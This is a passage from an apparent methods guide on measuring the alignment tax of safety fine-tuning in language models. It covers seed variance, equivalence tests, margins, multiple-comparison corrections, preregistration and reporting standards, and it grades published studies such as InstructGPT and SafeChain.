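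No number of questions makes up for too few training runs. If the scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ points, detecting a tax of t points against a control that also needs training takes about

2 × 7.85 × σ² / t²

runs per arm. For a 2-point tax, that is 4 runs per arm if σ is 1 and 35 if σ is 3. In Yuan's experiment, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.6 points on the tool-call task, 2.3 on extraction and 8.2 on the router task.

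Variation between seeds can also be lopsided, with one run scoring far below the others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. Two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7. Three runs are too few to show how often a run scores that low. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

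The experimenter should also check that changing the seed changes the model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared post-training methods on Qwen models and found that DPO scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K with three different seeds. The software that ordered the training data had never received the seed, so the three runs were identical and their error bars would have had zero width. After Li fixed the bug, DPO averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, which put the original score more than three standard deviations above the new mean.

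### Why "no significant difference" does not show "no tax"

A measured tax is statistically significant when a result at least that large would be unlikely if the true tax were zero. A non-significant result can mean that there is no tax or that the experiment was too small to detect one. SafeChain's tax on GPQA isn't significant by the unpaired interval, which includes zero but also a loss of almost 17 points.

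Treating "not significant" as "no loss" also rewards developers for running weak experiments, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real loss. Suppose alignment lowers a model's true score by 5 points and 20% of answers flip between right and wrong. An experimenter would find no significant tax about four times in five with 100 questions, but only about one time in twenty with 1,000.

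### The equivalence test step by step

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the tax is too large to ignore, and requires evidence against it. The usual version, TOST, has five steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the equivalence margin, such as 5 points.
2. Measure the tax and its standard error.
3. Test whether the tax is below the margin by dividing (5 − tax) by the standard error. The result must exceed a critical value, which is about 1.645 for large samples and higher when there are few seeds.
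4. Test whether the tax is above −5 in the same way, using (tax + 5).
5. Claim equivalence only if both tests pass.

This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, and the true tax can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

In Yuan's tool-call task, for example, the average tax over eight seeds was 3.52 points, with a standard deviation of 1.56, so the standard error was 1.56 / √8 = 0.55. The two test results are (5 − 3.52) / 0.55 ≈ 2.7 and (3.52 + 5) / 0.55 ≈ 15.5. Both exceed 1.895, the critical value for eight seeds, so both tests pass. The 90% interval runs from 2.47 to 4.56, which excludes both zero and 5. Judged by the seeds alone, the tax is real and smaller than the 5-point margin.

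Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. If alignment has no true effect and 10% of questions flip between right and wrong, showing that the difference is within a 2-point margin with 80% power takes about 2,100 questions. If the true tax is 1 point, it takes about 6,200, because the tax is then only 1 point from the margin.

Developers who care only about losses can skip step 4. The step is necessary if an unexpectedly large gain would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as test questions in the alignment data.

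The whole analysis is worth trying on a case where the true tax is zero. If it keeps showing a loss there, its error estimate is too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, cases with a known effect, to check that the analysis could detect a real difference.

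### Three verdicts from one experiment

Yuan set a 5-point margin before the main run. For each task, the 90% intervals across seeds and across test questions both had to lie inside the margin, and at least seven of the eight seeds had to have a tax between −5 and 5 points.

| Task | Average tax | Interval across seeds | Interval across questions | Seeds within 5 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
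| Extraction | 0.55 | −0.98 to 2.07 | −0.86 to 1.80 | 8 of 8 | Equivalent |
| Tool call | 3.52 | 2.47 to 4.56 | 1.95 to 5.31 | 7 of 8 | Equivalence not shown |
| Router | 30.16 | 24.66 to 35.65 | 25.47 to 34.92 | 0 of 8 | Not equivalent |

The two intervals for the tool-call task differ because they reflect different sources of chance variation. The interval across seeds shows how the average might change if Yuan trained more models and tested them on the same 160 questions. It is narrow because the eight models each lost a fairly similar number of questions. The interval across questions shows how the average might change if Yuan tested the same eight models on other questions.

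The 45 lost answers across the eight models came from only 17 questions, and five of those accounted for 28 of the losses. Seven of the eight models lost the same question. Without those five questions, the average tax would be about 1.4 points instead of 3.5. A new set of questions might contain more or fewer of this kind, so the interval is wide and its upper end exceeds 5 points.

Yuan calculated the question interval by resampling whole questions, keeping the eight models' answers to each question together. Treating all 1,280 answers as independent would have made the interval too narrow.

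Neither interval covers both kinds of chance variation. Roughly combining the two gives intervals of about 1.5 to 5.5 for the tool-call task and −1.5 to 2.6 for extraction, so the conclusions stay the same.

The tool-call task also came close to failing the condition on individual seeds. One seed had a tax of 6.25 points and another had exactly 5.00, which Yuan counted as inside the margin, although the plan hadn't specified how to treat a tax equal to the margin. Two of the eight seeds repeated pilot runs that Yuan had seen before fixing the plan, but leaving them out didn't change any verdict.

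### Choosing the margin

Yuan says the 5-point margin was a matter of judgement and didn't come from an outside standard. It equals eight of the 160 questions. A task with no true loss would pass the test across seeds more than 99% of the time. This pass rate is a good reason to think the experiment could succeed, but it doesn't show that a 5-point loss is negligible.

The verdicts depend heavily on the choice of margin. With a margin of 6 points, the tool-call task would have met all three conditions. With a margin of 3, extraction would have failed because two of its eight seeds lost more than 3 points, although both of its intervals would still have passed.

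Converting the margin into training compute helps show whether it is reasonable. If a benchmark gains 3 points per doubling of compute, as in the earlier hypothetical, a 5-point loss is equivalent to losing 1 − 2^(−5/3), or about 68%, of the training compute, which few developers would call negligible. A 2-point loss is equivalent to losing 37%.

The best margin is the smallest loss that would change someone's decision, such as a developer's decision to deploy the aligned model or a customer's decision to switch to a competitor. This margin will often differ between benchmarks. Five points is a modest loss for a model that scores 85% on ARC Easy, but nearly half the score of a model that gets 11% on PopQA. An average over many benchmarks needs a smaller margin than a single benchmark, because a large loss on one skill barely changes the average.

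Sometimes an experiment is too imprecise to rule out the smallest loss that matters. The experimenter should then add questions and seeds, or report the interval without claiming equivalence. Widening the margin until the test passes defeats the purpose of the test.

### Many comparisons at once

Testing more benchmarks raises the chance of a false alarm. If alignment has no effect on any of seven independent benchmarks and the experimenter tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. SafeChain's tax on MATH500 has an unpaired p-value of about 3%, which is no longer significant when the correction for three benchmarks lowers the threshold to 1.7%.

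Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are less strict. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies either method to every comparison, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

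Li's study shows the value and limits of correcting for multiple comparisons. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds each, and tested them on GSM8K. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.12 points higher than ordinary DPO (p = 0.013). That would be significant in a single comparison, but it misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 19 ≈ 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

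Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains, but the experiment was too small to show this. Ordinary DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods with this spread is about 1.4 points. The smallest gain detectable with 80% power is therefore more than 4 points, and larger still after correcting for multiple comparisons. Li's claim of 80% power to detect a 1-point effect doesn't fit this spread. An interval for ORPO's gain that allows for 19 comparisons runs from about −2 to 10 points, so ORPO might be no better than DPO or much better.

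Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, which suggests that the seed bug affected them too. If so, each method's five models should be identical and give identical answers at temperature zero, but Li's table shows scores varying between seeds for every method.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to declare a loss, which benefits a developer who hopes to find none. Someone could add irrelevant benchmarks until no loss was statistically significant. To prevent this, the experimenter can choose one weighted average as the main result in advance, test it without a correction, and apply corrections only when searching individual benchmarks for losses.

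Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when the claim requires every task to pass. Yuan would have claimed that capability survived only if all three tasks passed. If the tax on any task truly exceeded the margin, that task had at most about a 5% chance of passing by mistake. Requiring all three to pass makes success harder, though, because three independent tasks that each have a 90% chance of passing will all pass only 73% of the time.

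### When only one pretraining run is affordable

Many research groups can repeat a fine-tuning run with eight seeds, but repeating pretraining usually isn't feasible. Tice and colleagues, who couldn't afford to repeat their pretraining runs, cite research that found training fairly stable across seeds. They also tested alignment with several wordings of each prompt and at several checkpoints in midtraining. These checks are useful for seeing how one trained model responds to different tests, but they don't show how another run would turn out.

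Repeating only the end of pretraining is a substitute that takes less compute. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had finished 90% of its pretraining and ran the last 10% three times, each time with different data. Across ten tasks, the standard deviation between the three versions ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points, and the standard deviation of the ten-task average was 0.1 points. Two extra endings add about 20% to the compute of one pretraining run, or roughly 4,000 processor-hours for a run the size of Tice and colleagues'.

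This method probably underestimates the noise, because the three versions share the first 90% of their training. *Mini-Model Adaptation* (2022) repeated the pretraining of a small Arabic model with different seeds. Scores across four runs ranged from 67.7 to 69.6 on one task and from 49.6 to 52.7 on another, and the best run on the first task was the worst on the second. Each score is already an average over five fine-tuning runs, so most of the spread probably comes from pretraining.

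If Tice and colleagues' experiment had similar noise, the 11-point losses on ARC Easy and PIQA are far too large to be chance, but the 1- and 2-point losses on PopQA, MMLU and CUTE could be. This is only a rough guide, because both noise estimates come from smaller models with different training data. The taxes for the different versions also aren't independent evidence, since they all use the same baseline. If the baseline's scores were unusually high by chance, every tax estimate would be too high.

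Post-training was tiny compared with pretraining, so Tice and colleagues could have repeated it with several seeds for each pretrained model using little extra compute. That would have shown how much of the variation comes from post-training, though not how much comes from pretraining.

With one run per arm, the safest claim is about the particular models, for example, that this aligned model scored 4.6 points lower than this baseline. To claim that the method causes "no loss", we need an estimate of seed noise from other runs. Suppose a smaller experiment suggests that the average score varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two runs then has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points, even with unlimited test questions. If the measured tax is 0.5 points, its 90% interval runs from −1.8 to 2.8, so we can claim equivalence within 3 points but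 not within 2.

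## Writing the protocol and reporting the result

How strong a claim experimenters can make about an alignment tax depends on which models they trained and what they decided before seeing the results. They should write these decisions down in a protocol detailed enough for another team to run the experiment.

### The protocol in order

Here is a protocol for a hypothetical repeat of Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B.

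1. Question and unit: how many benchmark points does the refusal content of DirectRefusal remove? The tax is the placebo control's score minus the aligned model's. Tokens per answer go in a separate row of the results.
2. Branch checkpoint: the released s1.1-32B. The experimenter confirms that every run loads the same file by comparing hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents), as Yuan did for all eight runs.
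3. Arms: the aligned arm, the placebo control, the capability-only control and the continued-pretraining baseline, with three seeds each.
4. Compute ledger: the compute that each arm uses, including any spent on writing its data. If alignment used less than about 1% of the pretraining compute, as it did here, the branch checkpoint replaces the continued-pretraining baseline.
5. Checkpoint schedule: one sixteenth, one eighth, a quarter and half of the way through the run, and at the end. The last checkpoint gives the main result. The experimenter measures the rate of harmful answers at all five.
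6. Benchmarks: a list of skills, the tests for each, their weights, and the rule for scoring refusals.
7. Equal prompts and equal tuning effort for every arm.
8. Equivalence margin: 2 points for the weighted average and 3 for each skill, with the decision that a larger loss would change.
9. Analysis: the formula for the interval, the treatment of collapsed runs, and the correction for testing several skills.
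10. Wording: the sentence that the experimenter will publish for each possible outcome.

Treating models equally is harder in prompting than in scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from nine countries and the European Union for people who test AI models. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but its advice on prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A test of what a model can do gives little information if the prompt works badly with that model.

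An alignment tax is a difference in capability, so each arm should have a prompt that suits it. If the experimenter searches for a better prompt only for the aligned model, the tax will look too small. It is fairer to try the same short list of prompts and sampling settings on every arm with practice questions, then use each arm's best combination in the final test. Training settings should be chosen the same way, except that the placebo arm uses the aligned arm's settings.

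The questions used for tuning must be separate from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and the rest for the final score, though its guide adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. On GPQA, this split would leave only 40 to 59 of the 198 questions for the final score, and the unpaired standard error of a tax would be about 9 to 11 points. For small benchmarks, it's better to tune the prompts on different questions of the same kind and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

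### Wording for each outcome

The experimenter can write the conclusions before the experiment, because only a few outcomes are possible. These are for a margin of 2 points:

| 90% interval for the tax | Wording allowed |
|---|---|
| Includes zero and ends below 2 | "Any loss is smaller than 2 points" |
| Starts above zero and ends below 2 | "There is a loss, but it is smaller than 2 points" |
| Starts between zero and 2 and ends above 2 | "There is a loss, and it may exceed 2 points" |
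| Starts above 2 | "The loss is larger than 2 points" |
| Includes zero and ends above 2 | "The experiment can't rule out a loss of 2 points" |
| Ends below zero | "There is a gain", after a check for test questions in the training data |

None of these sentences claims that there is no loss at all, because no experiment can show that.

The wording must also fit the control. The claim that the safety content itself lowered the score needs an experiment with a placebo.

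### What the full and minimal versions cost

The full version has four arms, three seeds and five checkpoints, so the experimenter trains 12 models and runs the whole benchmark portfolio 60 times. With about 14,500 questions, the size of *CapTrack*, that is about 870,000 answers. Yuan's much smaller study tested 40 saved models on 480 questions each, or 19,200 answers, and its training fitted into two periods of the processor quota on Kaggle, an online data science platform.

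Whether testing or training takes more compute depends on the length of the alignment run. Suppose an answer averages 1,000 tokens. One evaluation of the portfolio then generates 14.5 million tokens, which takes as much compute as training on about 4.8 million. Sixty evaluations take as much compute as training on 290 million tokens, whereas twelve runs the size of DirectRefusal train on only about 30 million. The hypothetical RLHF run in the earlier ledger takes compute equivalent to 6.5 billion pretraining tokens, so twelve such runs take the equivalent of 78 billion, and testing adds less than half a percent. Testing fewer checkpoints therefore saves the most compute when the alignment run is short, and training fewer models saves the most when it is long.

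The International Network leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritise. For an alignment tax, the priorities depend on which claims the experimenter can do without. This table shows the design with parts removed one at a time, starting with the part whose loss matters least. Every version of the design also needs one test of the branch checkpoint.

| Version | Training runs | Evaluations | Claim no longer allowed |
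|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 60 | |
| Without the continued-pretraining baseline | 9 | 45 | How much more pretraining would have gained (negligible for a short run) |
| Whole portfolio on the last checkpoint only | 9 | 9 | How the tax changed during training, or how it compares with another method's at equal alignment |
| Aligned arm and placebo only (minimal version) | 6 | 6 | What the developer gave up by not training on tasks |
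| One seed per arm | 2 | 2 | Anything about the method in general, as opposed to these two models |

An experimenter who can't afford to test the middle checkpoints should still save them, to test later if more funding arrives. Dropping benchmarks also cuts costs, but the claim then covers only the skills that the remaining benchmarks test.

Three seeds may be too few to support a claim that any loss is small. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as they did on Yuan's extraction task. With three seeds in each of two arms, the 90% interval is the measured tax ± 4.0 points, so the experiment cannot show that the loss is below a 3-point margin even if the measured tax is zero. With eight seeds per arm, the interval is ± 2.0 points. An experimenter making this claim should train eight seeds each of the aligned arm and the placebo, and test only the last checkpoint.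 That takes 16 training runs and 16 evaluations, far fewer evaluations than the full version.

### Preregistration in Yuan's study

Preregistration means fixing the protocol before collecting the data, so that nobody can adjust the margin or the choice of tests to fit the results. Yuan froze the plan in two notes dated 11 and 18 June 2026. Before the main run, Yuan had fixed:

- the main outcome, which was accuracy at step 180
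- the 5-point margin and the three conditions for equivalence
- the 160 questions for each task, up from 80 in an earlier version to give the test more power
- the lenient scoring rule for the extraction task
- the conclusion for each result, with a separate verdict for each task unless all three passed

Yuan had already run a pilot with two of the eight seeds. Training was exactly repeatable, so the main run reproduced the pilot's models at every checkpoint except seed 1's last, which the pilot never reached because it stopped early, at step 156. For the six new seeds, the average tax was 0.21 points on extraction, 3.33 on the tool-call task and 32.50 on the router task, close to the results for all eight.

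Two predictions failed in the main run. Yuan predicted that all three tasks would stay within the margin, but the seed 0 model lost 29 points on the router task. Yuan probably had reason to doubt this prediction already, because the pilot had tested that task. Yuan also predicted that, on 98 preference pairs kept out of training, the preference margin would be larger for pairs about writing style than for pairs about tool calls at each of four checkpoints. This was true at two checkpoints with the model compressed to 4 bits and at none with 16-bit numbers. The plan hadn't specified a number format, so it was unclear which result should count.

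The experiment also departed from the plan. Yuan had planned to save every checkpoint at a fixed step, but the software saved the three middle ones when the margin crossed a threshold. This didn't affect the main outcome at step 180. Of the eight secondary measurements in the plan, Yuan made three only after training, from the saved models, and reported two others only in part. A table in the paper gives the status of all eight, a good practice to copy because it makes missing results easy to spot.

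The dates on the notes come from Yuan's own records, and Yuan made the repository public only months later. Yuan acknowledges that nobody independent timestamped the notes, so readers have to trust that the plan came before the results. The failed predictions are mildly reassuring, because someone inventing a plan afterwards would probably have chosen predictions that came true. An experimenter can avoid this doubt by depositing the protocol in a public registry or sending it to someone outside the project before training starts.

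### What current reporting standards require

None of the current standards and guides below requires or recommends a control arm. They are written for people who test a model, often one that another organisation trained, whereas an alignment tax is an effect of training. An experimenter could follow all of them and still publish a simple before-and-after difference as the tax. They are useful for reporting each model's scores.

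In January 2026, the US agency NIST published draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The International Network built its guide on that draft. For a tax report, its most useful recommendations are to choose the number of questions with a power calculation, collect several answers to each question, and publish uncertainty with the results. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and discarded, and save full logs with the model and code versions. The guide calls preregistration best practice. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

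McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a checklist for companies that publish tests of whether their models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Several items apply equally well to a tax:

- the number of questions, the number of runs and the uncertainty
- the exact model version and the safety measures that were active during testing, which affect how many questions the model refuses
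- results under alternative test conditions
- human performance on the same test, or another comparison point with an explanation
- the results that would have overturned the conclusion, and whether the company preregistered them

The comparison point could be a placebo control, the model before alignment, or a competitor's model. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM judges how clearly a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. They cite machine learning's reproducibility checklists as a precedent.

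*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) derives a framework for reporting evaluations from a review of 52 papers and applies part of it to more than 100,000 published results. The framework includes preregistration, and the closest it comes to a control is its heading for "pilot & baselines". For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. It is therefore risky to compare a control's score from one organisation with an aligned model's score from another, because the difference caused by who ran the test may be larger than the tax.

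In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This matters because a company measuring the tax of its own alignment method benefits from a low estimate. The department also wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, because the two intervals overlap.

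An alignment tax can be statistically significant even when the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a control answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and an aligned model answers 650. Their 95% intervals, 67.2–72.8% and 62.0–68.0%, overlap, but even the unpaired formula gives a tax of 5.0 ± 4.1 points, an interval that excludes zero. A report therefore needs an interval for the difference as well as for each score.

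Any of this would improve on common practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A results table and a tax statement

This invented table shows the main result of an experiment with eight seeds for each trained arm. Scores are percentages, and refusals count as wrong answers. The intervals account for variation across both seeds and questions, and the margins come from the protocol.

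| | Branch checkpoint | Capability-only control | Placebo control | Aligned model | Tax against placebo | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 62.0 | 62.4 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Maths | 71.0 | 73.0 | 66.0 | 61.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 to 5.9 |
| Instruction following | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 | −1.1 | −2.6 to 0.4 |
| Tool use | 55.0 | 56.4 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 0.7 | −1.9 to 3.3 |
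| Average | 66.5 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Harmful answers (%) | 41 | 42 | 43 | 3 | | |
| Harmless test questions refused (%) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | | |
| Tokens per answer | 1,900 | 1,950 | 1,400 | 1,350 | | |

The average tax is 1.0 point against the placebo, 2.8 against the branch checkpoint and 4.0 against the capability-only control, so a tax reported without its control is ambiguous. The average also hides a large loss in maths. The token counts show that both fine-tuned models learned to write shorter answers, which may explain part of the 5 points the placebo lost in maths.

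The experimenter could summarise the result in two sentences:

> Eight models fine-tuned on our safety data scored 1.0 point lower across four skills than eight placebo models from the same checkpoint (90% interval 0.1 to 1.9, inside our preregistered 2-point margin), and they gave harmful answers 3% of the time instead of 43%. The loss in maths was 4.1 points (2.3 to 5.9), so the true loss may exceed our 3-point margin for a single skill. We also can't rule out a 3-point loss in tool use. We tested only one starting model and one training recipe.

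## How published tax claims measure up

Researchers have published estimates of alignment taxes, and claims to have avoided them, since at least 2021. Many of these studies were designed mainly for another purpose, such as testing whether a new method reduces the tax. Gaps in their design aren't necessarily mistakes, but they do limit what the results can support.

Six criteria from the protocol cover the most important choices:

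- **Baseline:** the study has a continued-pretraining baseline, or alignment used so little compute (under about 1% of pretraining) that the branch checkpoint can replace it.
- **Control:** the study has a capability-only or placebo control.
- **Checkpoints:** the researchers measured capability at several points in alignment training.
- **Benchmarks:** the tests cover skills likely to improve and skills likely to suffer, and leave room for scores to move.
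- **Uncertainty:** intervals cover both the choice of questions and the training seed.
- **Checkable:** outsiders can get the data, models or outputs.

The table shows grades for nine studies. The earliest, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), describes an attempt to align models with only a prompt. A dash means that a criterion doesn't apply, because a prompt involves no training. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the safety dataset that Huang and colleagues later used.

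| Study | Baseline | Control | Checkpoints | Benchmarks | Uncertainty | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | – | Not met | – | Partly | Not stated | Partly |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Lin and colleagues | Met | Not met | Met | Partly | Not met | Met |
| Jiang and colleagues | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Met |
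| Huang and colleagues | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Met |
| Sun and colleagues | Met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met | Met |
| Tice and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not met | Met |
| Harmon and colleagues | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Yuan | Met | Not met | Met | Partly | Met | Met |

None of the nine studies is rated "met" on controls, so none can separate the effect of alignment content from the side effects of fine-tuning or prompting in general. Most meet the baseline criterion only because their alignment runs were tiny.

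### Aligning a model with a prompt

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic studied how far a prompt alone could make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Two of them wrote fourteen imaginary conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The team tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without this text in front of each question.

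The prompt made the models less toxic and improved their scores on about 200 pairs of responses that Askell and colleagues had written to test alignment. Those scores partly measure capability, which the team did not try to separate from alignment. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt.

The paper measured the tax on three capability tests. In HumanEval and QuixBugs, a model writes short Python programs. With the prompt, the smaller models did much worse on both, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. In Lambada, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions changed the scores much more than the prompt did.

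This comparison is cleaner than most because the model's parameters are identical in both conditions. But when the researchers added the prompt, they also presented each question as a dialogue between a person and an assistant. It would help to test a placebo prompt of fourteen conversations with the same length and format, but with an assistant that isn't especially helpful or honest. If large models also wrote better programs after the placebo, the gain would come from the dialogue format or from having a long prompt.

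The tax also looks larger in other units. At a typical 1.3 tokens per word, the 4,600-word prompt took up about 6,000 tokens, or about three-quarters of the 8,192 these models could read at a time. It also used computation on every request, unless the developer stored the processed prompt for reuse.

Askell and colleagues avoided this with context distillation, which trains the model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The training loss is

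KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the prompt were in its context, which ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt doesn't do. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but doesn't predict 64 at the start of a text.

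The distilled models also had a small tax on Lambada. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation slightly reduces quality.

Context distillation has an unusually simple control, the original model. Distilling an empty prompt would train the model to match its own predictions, which would change nothing. The remaining step is to distil a placebo prompt and compare the resulting model with the original.

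The study supports only the claim that a light intervention hardly affected coding and word prediction in models that were large by 2021 standards. Askell and colleagues warn that more intensive alignment could still have a tax.

### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage) and French-to-English translation. They called this an alignment tax.

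The researchers mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to pull the model back towards its old abilities. This greatly reduced the losses in ability, and human labellers liked the answers as much as before.

The comparison between RLHF with and without the mixing is the strongest evidence, because the two versions share a starting model and pipeline. It shows that developers could avoid part of the loss, but not what caused the rest, such as the 4.45 points by which InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on SQuADv2. The supervised stage may have caused most of that gap, since the SFT model scored even lower.

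Ouyang and colleagues also trained something close to a capability-only control. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two collections of public language tasks with written instructions, FLAN and T0. These models started from the same place as InstructGPT but learned from ordinary tasks instead of human preferences. Labellers compared each model's answers to customers' prompts with those of the SFT model:

| Model | Preferred to the SFT model (%) |
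|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4 ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 29.8 ± 2 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 26.8 ± 2 |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as slightly worse than the SFT model, but their win rates against it are far below the 50% expected from an even match.

The comparison of InstructGPT with the FLAN and T0 models measures how much worse OpenAI's model would have served customers if it had been trained on public tasks instead of human feedback. An alignment tax is the performance lost by training on human feedback. To estimate it, we would need the FLAN and T0 models' scores on the tests where InstructGPT did worse. Those scores would need careful interpretation. Both collections consist of public datasets, so the models may have trained on SQuAD, DROP or similar datasets. Their training also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, while InstructGPT's continued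 with reinforcement learning.

How much the lost points mattered depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Labellers sorted a set of customers' prompts by use, and 45.6% asked the model to generate text, 2.6% to answer questions about a supplied text, and 1.9% to extract information. SQuAD and DROP mostly test the last two uses, so a benchmark portfolio weighted by customers' prompts would give them less than 5% of the total weight.

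InstructGPT's results support the claims that RLHF can lower scores on older language benchmarks and that mixing in pretraining text recovers much of the loss. They don't reliably measure the size of the tax on the tasks customers had in mind.

### The dispute over SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues claim that fine-tuning on SafeChain makes reasoning models safer while preserving their performance on six maths and coding tests. Huang and colleagues say their own results contradict this.

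Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain from 50,000 requests in an existing dataset, WildJailbreak. They had DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-70B answer each request five times, kept a request only if an automatic filter judged all five answers safe, and then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 (55%) contain harmless requests.

They fine-tuned two small reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on this data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same requests with safe answers written by GPT-3.5, an older chat model. The last two rows give the share of safe responses on two safety tests.

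| | R1-7B before | SafeChain | GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B before | SafeChain | GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
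| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| Average | 53.6 | 58.2 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| StrongReject (safe) | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak (safe) | 49.6 | 61.2 | 96.8 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 97.2 |

SafeChain's average tax over the six tests is −4.6 points for R1-7B and −5.8 for R1-8B, so the models appear to have improved. Most of the improvement comes from a few tests.

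R1-7B's largest gain was on HumanEval, where it went from 64 to 104 correct answers out of 164. The increase is too large to be chance, but fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers raised the number to 102, so the gain doesn't depend on SafeChain's chains of thought. Perhaps R1-7B had a fault that almost any fine-tuning on tidy answers would fix. Jiang and colleagues had to penalise repetition in the coding tests because the models often repeated themselves, so the original model may have lost points for the form of its answers. Without HumanEval and MBPP, R1-7B's tax is 1.9 points.

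R1-8B's largest gain was on AIME, from 5 to 13 of 30 problems. On its own, this gain has a p-value of about 2% under the unpaired formula. But the table contains twelve comparisons between a SafeChain model and its starting point, and the gain misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.4% for that many comparisons. R1-7B lost two problems on the same test. Without AIME, R1-8B's overall gain shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.6.

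Huang and colleagues reported an average tax of 7.09 points when they aligned s1.1-32B with SafeChain. On the tests that both papers used, the results are closer than either paper suggests:

| Model | Tax on MATH-500 | Tax on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | −0.2 | 6.7 |
| R1-8B | 3.4 | −26.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 4.2 | 10.0 |

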